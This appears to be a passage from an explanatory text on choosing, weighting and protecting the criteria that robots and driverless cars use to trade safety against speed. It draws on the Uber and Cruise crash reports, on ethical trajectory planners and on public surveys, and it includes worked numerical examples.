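On the local scale, the robot chooses to stop when it compares three actions. If a reckless fourth action is added, it chooses to pass slowly instead, even though the fourth action was never a serious option and nothing about the patient has changed. A reviewer should therefore ask for the range of every criterion as well as its weight.

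### When marks may be added

Even well-scaled marks should not always be added together. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for doing so in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on the subject. Put simply, the value of a change in one criterion must not depend on the level of another. A weighted score is built on this assumption. With a weight of 0.3, raising punctuality from 0.6 to 0.7 always adds 0.03 to the score, whether the robot is alone in the corridor or about to hit someone.

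A practical test in the manual is whether someone can mark the options on one criterion without knowing their marks on the others. In its example, trifle fails the test because its appeal depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts of each will not predict which trifle a person prefers.

Speed and distance fail the test for a robot passing people. Suppose that in a million passes the robot would injure one person if it went slowly and kept its distance, two if it went fast and kept its distance, two if it went slowly and came close, and 100 if it went fast and came close. If a designer scores speed and distance separately, no pair of weights fits all four cases. Adding one injury for each fits the first three but predicts only three injuries for a fast, close pass. Raising each penalty to 49.5 brings that prediction up to 100, but a slow, close pass then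 counts as 50.5 injuries, about 25 times its real risk, and the robot would keep stopping for people it could safely pass.

The designer can fix this by replacing speed and distance with a single criterion, the risk of injury, calculated from both. The manual recommends merging criteria like this. It also mentions rejecting any option that falls below a minimum level, since preferences among the remaining options are then usually independent. If neither works, the designer needs a formula more complicated than a sum.

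Adding the marks requires a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. One robot might have an even chance of delivering the blood on time without hurting the patient, or of hurting the patient and arriving late. Another might have an even chance of hurting the patient but arriving on time, or of hurting nobody but arriving late. Both injure someone half the time and are late half the time, so any weighted sum of the two criteria rates them equally. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second robot because one medical team would struggle to handle an injury and a delay at once, in which case it should not simply add the marks.

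### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the hospital's operations manager asks the designer to include "throughput", the number of deliveries per shift. The request seems modest, so the designer gives it a weight of 0.1. A faster pass improves throughput exactly as it improves punctuality, so throughput gets the same marks as punctuality. The weights now add to 1.1, so the designer divides each by 1.1 to bring the sum back to one.

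| Action | Safety × 0.636 | Punctuality × 0.273 | Throughput × 0.091 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.091 | **0.809** |
| Pass slowly | 0.573 | 0.164 | 0.055 | 0.791 |
| Stop and wait | 0.636 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.673 |

Safety's share of the total weight has fallen from 0.70 to 0.636, and the robot now passes the patient at full speed, although nobody chose to value safety less. A throughput weight of just over 0.05 would have been enough to cause this change in behaviour.

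The change came from adding a second criterion that always gives faster actions a higher score. The rescaling did not cause it, since rescaling doesn't alter the order of the totals, and neither did the fall in safety's share by itself. If the new criterion had been battery use, and all three actions had used the same amount, safety's share would still have fallen to 0.636, but the robot would have kept passing slowly. An approver who checks only whether safety still has the largest weight will miss the second criterion's effect.

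Two criteria can rise and fall together without being duplicates. The manual describes a drug company that scores new compounds on both commercial value and unmet medical need. These usually go together, since a widespread and serious disease is also a large market. One can test whether they are duplicates by imagining two compounds that would earn the same amount and differ only in how much medical need they meet. Anyone who prefers the compound that meets the greater need cares about medical need separately from commercial value.

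The hospital can ask the same question about two equally punctual robots, one of which completes more deliveries. If the manager values the extra deliveries only because fewer of them are late, the designer should remove throughput from the score. If the extra deliveries would let the hospital run fewer robots in its corridors, that is a separate benefit, and the designer should measure it directly. Safety can be double-counted too. Clearance, closing speed and time to collision all partly measure the chance of hitting someone, so a score that includes all three gives safety more influence than its stated weight suggests. That may be harmless or even welcome, but whoever approves the weights should know about it.

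### The Uber crash in Tempe

Even a perfect list of criteria is of little use if the options are scored wrongly on them. The reports on two well-documented crashes describe faults other than giving too little weight to people's safety, which is an easy conclusion to draw after an accident.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had equipped with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

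| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing repeatedly | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
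| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her from about 350 feet away, so the first fault was in how the software interpreted the sensor data. Whenever the software changed its label for an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. This situation was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had sometimes met people crossing there or on similar roads.

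The second fault was in how the software chose its response. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The rule counted only whether a collision happened, so it gave no weight to hitting a person more slowly.

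The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of that omission's effect. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and also limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, braking at once would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Under the looser build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These figures ignore delays in the brakes, but they suggest that the build-up limit mattered at least as much as the one-second delay.

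Uber had set the trade-off between unnecessary braking and missed emergencies in fixed rules, and the NTSB did not attribute the crash to a weight. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

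Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This simpler system could probably have saved her by recognising only that a person was in the way.

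### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and filed its analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

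Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision between the two, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route. The taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and it later sped up slightly. To avoid her entirely, the taxi would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her, which was when she landed in its lane, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before.

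The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. The taxi stopped for good only after her body had made a wheel slip and the car detected a fault in its own movement.

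Cruise's consultants therefore concluded that the root cause was a wrong input, the location of the impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. They also found that the software had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but that this didn't change its response, because after a collision it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person.

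The safety engineer Philip Koopman puts more of the blame on the response itself. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that a car should not move after hitting what may be a person until someone has established where that person is. Remote staff had a video and audio connection to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. He suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged the design.

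Koopman's argument is more useful for a designer, because sensors will sometimes fail at close range and maps will always contain errors. The software passed on "side impact" as a fact. If it had passed on even a small probability that somebody was under the car, the next step could have compared the harm of dragging a person with the harm of blocking a lane for a few minutes. Cruise's remedy changed the response after a collision. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and stated that an updated taxi would have stayed still.

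Exponent did not identify a weight as a cause either. Outsiders cannot fully check this, since Cruise blacked out most of the published description of its planner, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical reports present the company as favorably as possible. But as long as the software wrongly located the woman beside the car, a larger weight on pedestrian safety would have done little to keep the car from moving.

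### Recognising a bad list

Some faults in a list of criteria show up before anyone gets hurt. If the people marking actions on one criterion keep checking the marks for another, the two criteria overlap or depend on each other. If the robot behaves badly in a simulation with perfect sensors and maps, and no mark reflects what was bad about it, the list is missing an outcome. Knox and colleagues published a set of checks for driving software that covers both missing and redundant criteria. A criterion on which every action gets the same mark looks useless, but the manual advises caution before deleting it, because later options may differ on that criterion. For example, a hospital that tests its robot only in empty corridors would find that the mark for "alarm to patients" never changes, though it could with patients present.

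Adding a criterion is sometimes the right way to account for a missing outcome, but each addition makes overlaps harder to find. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a typical decision needs between six and twenty criteria, while a choice as complicated as the site for a nuclear waste facility may need more than a hundred. Six criteria form 15 pairs to check for double counting and dependence, and twenty form 190.

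The robot must also be able to measure any new criterion. Even a large weight on "risk of catching a drip line" changes nothing if the robot's sensors cannot detect the tube.

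## Setting the weights and deciding who sets them

After a designer has settled the criteria and their ranges, people still have to set the weights, such as the hospital robot's 0.7 and 0.3. They can do this by watching what the robot does and objecting, or by saying how much of one criterion they would give up for another.

### Four ways to find a weight

The designers whom Knox and colleagues surveyed usually set weights by trial and error. A designer picks a weight, watches the robot, and changes the weight if the behaviour looks wrong. For example, the hospital robot passes the patient at full speed when the safety weight is 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.7 it passes slowly, and a designer satisfied with that stops adjusting the weight.

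Any weight between about 0.67 and 0.83 would have produced the same behaviour in that corridor. But if a second patient is so unsteady that the safety marks fall to 0.55 for passing at full speed and 0.85 for passing slowly, a robot with a safety weight of 0.7 still passes slowly, while one with 0.8 stops. A designer who sets the weight after testing only the first patient chooses between these two behaviours without knowing it.

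Swing weighting, which the 2009 British manual on multi-criteria analysis recommends, has people compare the ranges that the criteria cover. Asking only whether safety is more important than punctuality is of little use, because nearly everyone will say yes whatever the ranges are. Suppose safety runs from an expected harm of 0.01 to none, and punctuality from a minute late to on time. People imagine an action that is worst on both and say which they would improve first. They pick safety, so the swing from worst to best on safety gets 100 points, and they judge the swing in punctuality to be worth 43. Dividing each by the total of 143 gives weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

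If the designer then stretches the safety scale to 0.02, the swing covers twice as much harm, so the same people should give it 200 points. The weights become 0.82 and 0.18, and the robot still passes slowly, because that option scores 0.888 against 0.877 for full speed. When the designer stretched the scale but left the weight at 0.7, the robot passed at full speed.

The ranges also let people outside the design team dispute a weight. On the original scales, the robot loses as many points for a bruise that is certain to happen as for a delay of 14,000 seconds, or just under four hours, and as many for a fracture as for a delay of 32 days. A nurse probably has no opinion about a weight of 0.7, but may well have one about whether avoiding a bruise is worth a four-hour wait for blood.

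Pairwise comparison breaks the judgement into smaller questions. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare criteria two at a time. If they call safety three times as important as punctuality, and punctuality twice as important as energy use, safety should be six times as important as energy use, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If they instead call safety four times as important as energy use, the inconsistency is visible, and a standard averaging method lowers safety's weight to about 0.63. These questions usually leave out the range of each criterion, which is the problem swing weighting was meant to address.

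People can compare actions instead. Given the marks in the corridor, someone who prefers the robot to pass slowly rather than at full speed has a safety weight above 0.67. If they also prefer passing slowly to stopping, their weight is below 0.83. If they want the robot to stop for the unsteady patient, their weight is above 0.77. Together, the three answers place it between 0.77 and 0.83.

With hundreds of answers from different people, some will conflict, and software has to find the weights that fit best. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers action A to action B as

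P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S(A) − S(B))))

where k describes how closely people's choices follow the score. Suppose that 100 members of staff watch clips of the first patient, and that 70 prefer passing slowly to full speed and 70 prefer it to stopping. The best-fitting safety weight is 0.75. If 90 had preferred it to full speed, the weight would be 0.79. The model treats the dissenters as people who share everyone else's values and made a mistake. Some of them may simply care more about the blood arriving on time.

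Software can also learn weights from demonstrations, by finding the weights under which a person's own actions would have scored best. If a porter passes the first patient slowly and stops for the second, those actions score best with a weight between 0.77 and 0.83. If a porter hurries during the demonstration because the shift is ending, the robot will learn to hurry all day.

### Measuring agreement with an expert

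The person who enters the weights is often not the person who knows the task. An engineer may have to work from a nurse's opinion of a dozen video clips, and needs some way to tell whether a proposed set of weights agrees with it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. The expert ranks pairs of recorded runs, the score ranks the same pairs, and the coefficient is

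(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the score and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the score, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Their driving example gives a safe trip 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four possibilities (a safe trip, the risky trip, staying parked and a crash) form six pairs. The score ranks five pairs as these people would and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

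The only disagreement in that example is the dangerous one, but the coefficient counts it no more heavily than a disagreement about comfort. Among 148 pairs, one such reversal would leave the coefficient at 0.99, so an engineer should read the list of disagreements as well as the coefficient.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple simulated creature that has to find food and water on a grid of 16 squares. Each participant worked under three conditions. They picked the function that trained the better creature 65 per cent of the time with only the reward functions, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. They were right 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with an added chart of where the rankings differed. The coefficient nearly gave participants the answer, because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking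 from the task's own measure of success, and a real nurse's ranking would be less reliable than that.

Choosing between two finished functions is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore had 11 practitioners tune all eight weights of a simulated moon lander. One researcher acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see how their weights scored each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each person's final weights.

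Landers trained on weights from the group with the coefficient touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five people. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the groups are tiny. The second group's average and standard error are exactly what would result if one person had succeeded every time and the other four never. It is more worrying for anyone deploying a robot that landers trained on the simulator's default weights succeeded every time. All the participants had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, and they changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 without it, but most still ended up with weights worse than the default.

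Muslimani and colleagues then had software choose the weights that best matched the 148 judgements. The resulting landers succeeded 70 per cent of the time, about as often as those tuned by people who could see the coefficient, so learning the weights may at least save labour.

Their experiments with the racing game Gran Turismo 7 show how much the learned weights depend on who supplies the preferences. The game's driving agent had a default weight of 0.5 for overtaking and a default penalty of 0.5 for collisions. When the comparisons favoured aggressive driving, the software learned an overtaking weight of 2.7 and almost no collision penalty. When they favoured timid driving, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. The choice of learning formula also mattered. Using the same 1,429 comparisons that favoured speed, the standard formula gave progress along the track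 a weight of 0.5, while the researchers' own formula gave it 7.0.

### A planner that scores how risk is shared

The corridor score has a single mark for safety, regardless of who is in danger. On a road, a manoeuvre that protects a car's passengers may endanger a cyclist, so the designer also has to weigh one person's risk against another's. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that uses explicit weights to do this and published the code (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022).

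The planner generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

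If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist speeds up by 4.7 metres per second and the car slows by 0.3. The model estimates the probability of a serious injury from this change in speed and the part of the vehicle hit, using curves fitted to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores property damage, age and gender. For each road user, the planner keeps the highest risk at any moment along the path.

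Three terms then describe how a path distributes these risks. The first is the average risk over all road users. The second is the average difference in risk between any two of them, which penalises inequality. The third, meant to protect the worst-off, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The planner multiplies each term by a weight, then sums the results along with penalties for discomfort and slow progress. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path exists.

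A hypothetical car overtaking a cyclist shows how the first two terms interact. The table gives risks in hundred-thousandths and assumes that the worst possible harm is the same on every path.

| Path | Risk to passengers | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 8 | 13.0 |
| Give room, near oncoming traffic | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | **6.5** |
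| Give room after the oncoming lane clears | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 |

The planner prefers the second path to the first, accepting a slightly higher average risk for a much fairer division, as its designers wanted. But it also prefers the second path to the third, although the third is safer for the passengers and no worse for the cyclist, so its choice is not Pareto-optimal. With two people, lowering the safer person's risk by one unit cuts the average by half a unit but raises the difference by a full unit. The planner therefore rejects such improvements unless inequality has less than half the weight of average risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and here it arises from weights that look neutral.

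Equal weights do not give the third (worst-off) term equal influence either. If a collision has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0005. With γ = 1, the worst-off term is 0.5, a thousand times larger. With γ = 10, it is about 0.001. Anyone who reviewed only the three weights would miss the exponent γ, which has more influence than any of them.

A further term reduces the weight the planner gives to risk borne by people who are responsible for the danger. The planner calculates where each road user could legally and physically be. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the person involved must have broken a rule, and the planner discounts part of their risk. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen objects that responsibility is more complicated, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. The printed formula is also flawed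 because it divides the average-risk term by the number of road users but leaves the deduction undivided. With three road users and a deduction of one half, a person at fault adds a third of their risk to the total the planner minimises and takes off a half, so endangering them would lower the total. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner should never do this without some other benefit, and dividing the deduction as well would prevent it.

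In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, they compared the ethical planner with a selfish version, which counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. Among each planner's 100 highest risks, the ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one did, and its own passengers to slightly more. In the simulated accidents, however, the two did similar amounts of harm to others. There were few accidents and the harm estimates were rough, so the result is better evidence that the planner shifts calculated risk than that it prevents injuries.

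All of this used equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues chose as an example. They wrote that the real values should come from a social consensus among all road users, and planned studies to find out what people prefer.

### What the successors changed

According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. Later planners have still kept much of the design.

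Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm model and the same three terms to train a neural network to drive. They chose a limit on the total ethical penalty instead of a fixed weight for subtracting it from the reward. The training program then raised or lowered the weight until the network's driving stayed within the limit.

In 75 recorded traffic scenes left out of training, the ethical driver's average risk to others was 0.071 under the strictest limit. A selfish version, which counted only its own risk, produced 0.099, and one without any ethical cost produced 0.398. The ethical driver was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish one at the two stricter limits, but not at the loosest. The spread between scenes was about as large as the averages, so the difference between 0.071 and 0.099 is weak evidence, but the gap to 0.398 is hard to attribute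 to chance. Engineers still set many numbers by hand, including the training penalties of 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, and the reward of 25 for reaching the destination.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also considers the danger as other road users would judge it. When a car overtakes in a driver's blind spot and cuts in, its planner may have calculated that there is enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their planner estimates how predictable the car's movements look from outside and averages the car's own risk with everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than when it considered only itself, and the risk per other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A version that considered only the others did worst overall, because it put the car's passengers in considerable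 danger for little further benefit to the others. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that could predict it are still at an early stage. They also chose to give the two perspectives equal weight.

### Who should choose

Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that designers are still mainly responsible for balancing safety, efficiency and ethics. This is convenient because designers understand how the weights affect the robot's behaviour, but they have no special knowledge of how many hours of delay a bruise is worth. A hospital that operates a robot sees late deliveries on every shift and injuries very rarely, so it will tend to notice when the safety weight is too high and overlook it when it is too low. Patients, who neither bought the robot nor agreed to be near it, bear the risk of injury.

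Geisslinger and colleagues mention the possibility of letting users choose the weights. If owners set them, or manufacturers set them to please owners, people outside the car will probably bear more of the risk than even the owners think right. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence for this and reports surveys of just over 1,900 Americans. In one of the surveys, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to own such cars but preferred one for themselves that would protect its passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

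The gap between what people endorse and what they want for themselves may be smaller for ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a car should divide everyday risks, such as how much room to leave on either side. The answers were strikingly similar across countries, and the gap disappeared. Most people considered how bad an accident would be as well as how likely it was. The survey covered only eight countries and respondents faced no consequences for their answers, but a question about half a metre of clearance is much closer to what a planner decides than a question about whom to kill.

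The largest attempt to ask the public about such decisions was the Moral Machine website, where visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status, a preference few ethicists would want to program into a car.

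The survey was a very large pairwise comparison, and software could fit weights to its results as easily as to the clips of the corridor. Critics object to using it this way. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises the philosopher Hubert Etienne's case against it and calls the moral compasses recorded by the website fickle, contradictory and error-prone. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that crash dilemmas of this kind have dominated the discussion, although driverless cars raise many other ethical problems. Li and Okhrin similarly argue that following distances and giving way at crossings matter more to public safety overall than extreme cases do.

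The sample was also self-selected, and young men were heavily overrepresented. Participants knew for certain who would die, whereas a planner has only probabilities and rarely has data on anyone's age. The results are good evidence that moral preferences differ between cultures, but they are of little use in deciding how much weight a planner should give to a cyclist's risk.

### Giving the affected people a say

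Participatory design gathers views from fewer people, with more care. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest organisation is often not the neediest. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of their own views by choosing between pairs of possible deliveries or by writing rules. The system counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go, and showed a human dispatcher the highest-ranked recipients. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly than the charity had before.

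The models voted by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. The same method could work in the hospital. For example, three groups might settle on different safety weights. A first choice would earn two points and a second choice would earn one.

| Group | Safety weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.9 | Stop and wait | Pass slowly | Full speed |
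| Porters | 0.7 | Pass slowly | Full speed | Stop and wait |
| Ward staff waiting for blood | 0.5 | Full speed | Pass slowly | Stop and wait |

Passing slowly wins with four points, against three for full speed and two for stopping. If the ward staff had more than twice as much say as each of the other groups, full speed would win. Lee and colleagues faced the same issue and let participants decide how much say each group should have. The participants gave the charity's own staff the most.

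Involving the people affected in setting the weights is easier at a food charity, where most of them deal with the charity regularly and a dispatcher has time to reject a bad suggestion. The patients a hospital robot will encounter are not in the hospital yet when its weights are set, and some could not take part even if they were. Former patients or an advocacy group would have to speak for them. The division of labour that worked for choosing the Denver police's bullets seems reasonable here too. Engineers would estimate how likely each injury is, and the people who would suffer the injury or the delay would say how much it matters.

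### What voting should not decide

Some weights should not be decided by public vote. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits setting victims off against one another, although under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The ban on distinguishing by age directly contradicts the preference of the Moral Machine's visitors for sparing the young.

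Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to cover driverless vehicles, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. The amended act gives human life the highest priority and prohibits the system from weighting lives further by personal characteristics when danger to human lives is unavoidable. A legislature can state a prohibition like this clearly, but it has left most of the other numbers to manufacturers. SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) presents research that criticises this.

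The prohibition is hard to apply because personal characteristics can enter a score in two places. A designer could give an old person's injury a smaller weight, which the commission plainly wanted to prevent. But age also affects the predicted harm, since the same blow injures an 80-year-old more seriously than a 30-year-old. Geisslinger and colleagues left age out altogether, so their planner underestimates the harm to old people and allows them no extra room.

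Including frailty in the prediction can also lead to unfair choices. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and steers towards the one wearing a helmet, because the expected injury is smaller. That would punish people for protecting themselves. The German act doesn't apply to a hospital robot, which is not a road vehicle, and it would be perverse to forbid the robot from slowing down for someone using a walking frame. A sensible reading might allow the robot to take more care around a frail person when doing so makes nobody else less safe, but require it to ignore frailty when it must choose between two people. The designer would have to build in that distinction, because a single expected-harm number cannot represent it.

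### Protecting the weights

Even after people have carefully agreed on the weights, somebody can change them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a robot that watched a player, a second robot standing in for a person, choose between two options in a simple game. The first robot had the right answer. It predicted the results of each action it could take and scored them by how well the player would do, so it helped the player win. The researchers then made a small change to the code that scored the results, and the robot misled the player for its own gain. After another small change, it tried to make the player lose.

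Nothing else in the robot had to change, because predicting what will harm someone is as useful for hurting them as for helping them. In the corridor example, changing the safety weight from 0.7 to −0.7 would be enough to make the robot squeeze past the patient at full speed, since that option would score 0.23 and stopping would score −0.67.

Vanderelst and Winfield name three people who might make such a change: an unscrupulous manufacturer, a user with access to the settings, and a hacker. Locks and passwords help against the last two. The hospital could require two people to approve any new weight, keep a record of every change, and have the robot check a digital signature on its settings before it starts. It could also rerun a fixed set of encounters after each change and keep the robot parked if its preferred actions differ from the expected ones, which would catch the minus sign immediately.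 None of this stops the manufacturer, who holds the keys, so an outside inspector needs to be able to read the weights, even if very few people can change them.

Some changes to the weights are legitimate. Gonzalez and colleagues suggested that rescue boats might change their own weights when time is running out, and a hospital may want faster deliveries during a major emergency. A designer can allow such changes within limits, for example by letting a ward manager set the safety weight only between 0.7 and 0.8.

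The ranges, the severity numbers and exponents such as γ need the same protection. Doubling the range of the hospital robot's safety scale would have the same effect on its choices as cutting the safety weight from 0.7 to about 0.54.

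## Deciding what may not be traded against safety

A weighted score is compensatory, meaning that a good mark on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another, however carefully people choose and protect the weights. Enough speed can therefore offset more risk. Engineers can respond to an aggressive robot by giving efficiency less weight, but Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that this still leaves safety as "just another factor to trade off".

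The scales determine how much risk the robot will accept to save time. On the hospital robot's scales, punctuality adds at most 0.3 to the total, which can offset an expected harm of 0.0043, or about a 1 in 47,000 chance of a fracture. This limit exists only because the punctuality mark stops falling after a minute. If the designer deducted 0.3 for every minute of delay without a cap, avoiding an hour's delay would offset a 1 in 780 chance of a fracture, and avoiding a longer delay would offset an even higher chance.

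The cap on the safety scale is also a problem, because any expected harm above 0.01 gets a safety mark of zero. A certain fracture therefore loses no more points than a 1 in 20,000 chance of one. If every available action had an expected harm above 0.01, the robot would take the fastest.

### Routes that no sum will choose

Adding up scores can also miss a compromise that people would prefer. Suppose the robot can reach the ward by three routes, each scored for risk and delay, with lower scores being better. The table shows each route's total under three weights for risk, with the remaining weight on delay. The last column shows the larger of each route's two scores.

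| Route | Risk | Delay | Total, risk weight 0.25 | Total, risk weight 0.5 | Total, risk weight 0.75 | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back corridor | 1 | 9 | 7 | **5** | **3** | 9 |
| Side passage | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Main hall | 9 | 1 | **3** | **5** | 7 | 9 |

No weights give the side passage the lowest total. The totals for the back corridor and the main hall always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less, while the side passage's total is always 6. Yet the side passage is Pareto-optimal, and a hospital might reasonably choose it because it is neither very risky nor very slow. A robot that minimises the larger of the two equally weighted costs chooses it.

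This happens in ordinary path planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) had a planner look for short paths that stayed well clear of two obstacles. The weighted sum found only a small part of the Pareto-optimal paths, and finer tuning of the weights could not have found the others. A path on one side of an obstacle does not change gradually into a path on the other side, so the curve of available trade-offs bends inward, and a weighted sum misses the paths there.

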